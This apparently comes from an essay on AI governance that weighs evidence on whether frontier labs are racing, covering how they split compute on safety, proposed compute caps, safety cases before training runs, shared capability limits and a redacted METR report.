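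In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if developers slowed down together. Others can check this prediction. If the safety share stays near 6% after rivals verifiably slow down, competition was not what kept it low.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable and 4% for other research. They propose then shifting computing power away from capabilities research, and estimate that capping its share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

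Written safety arguments would provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If these documents estimated the chance of a serious incident, researchers could later compare the estimates with what happened. Repeated underestimates would suggest that leaders misjudged the risk. If the estimates were accurate and leaders still went ahead, that would mean they knew the risk and accepted it.

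OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and Anthropic responded with a similar chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits, and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure excludes gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could respect a limit and still make its models much more capable. But if a company stopped at a limit after a rival had passed it, that would be evidence of how seriously it takes the risk.

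More sensitive records will be harder to get. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. A company would have good reason to withhold such information whether it was worried about a dangerous race or protecting its lead.
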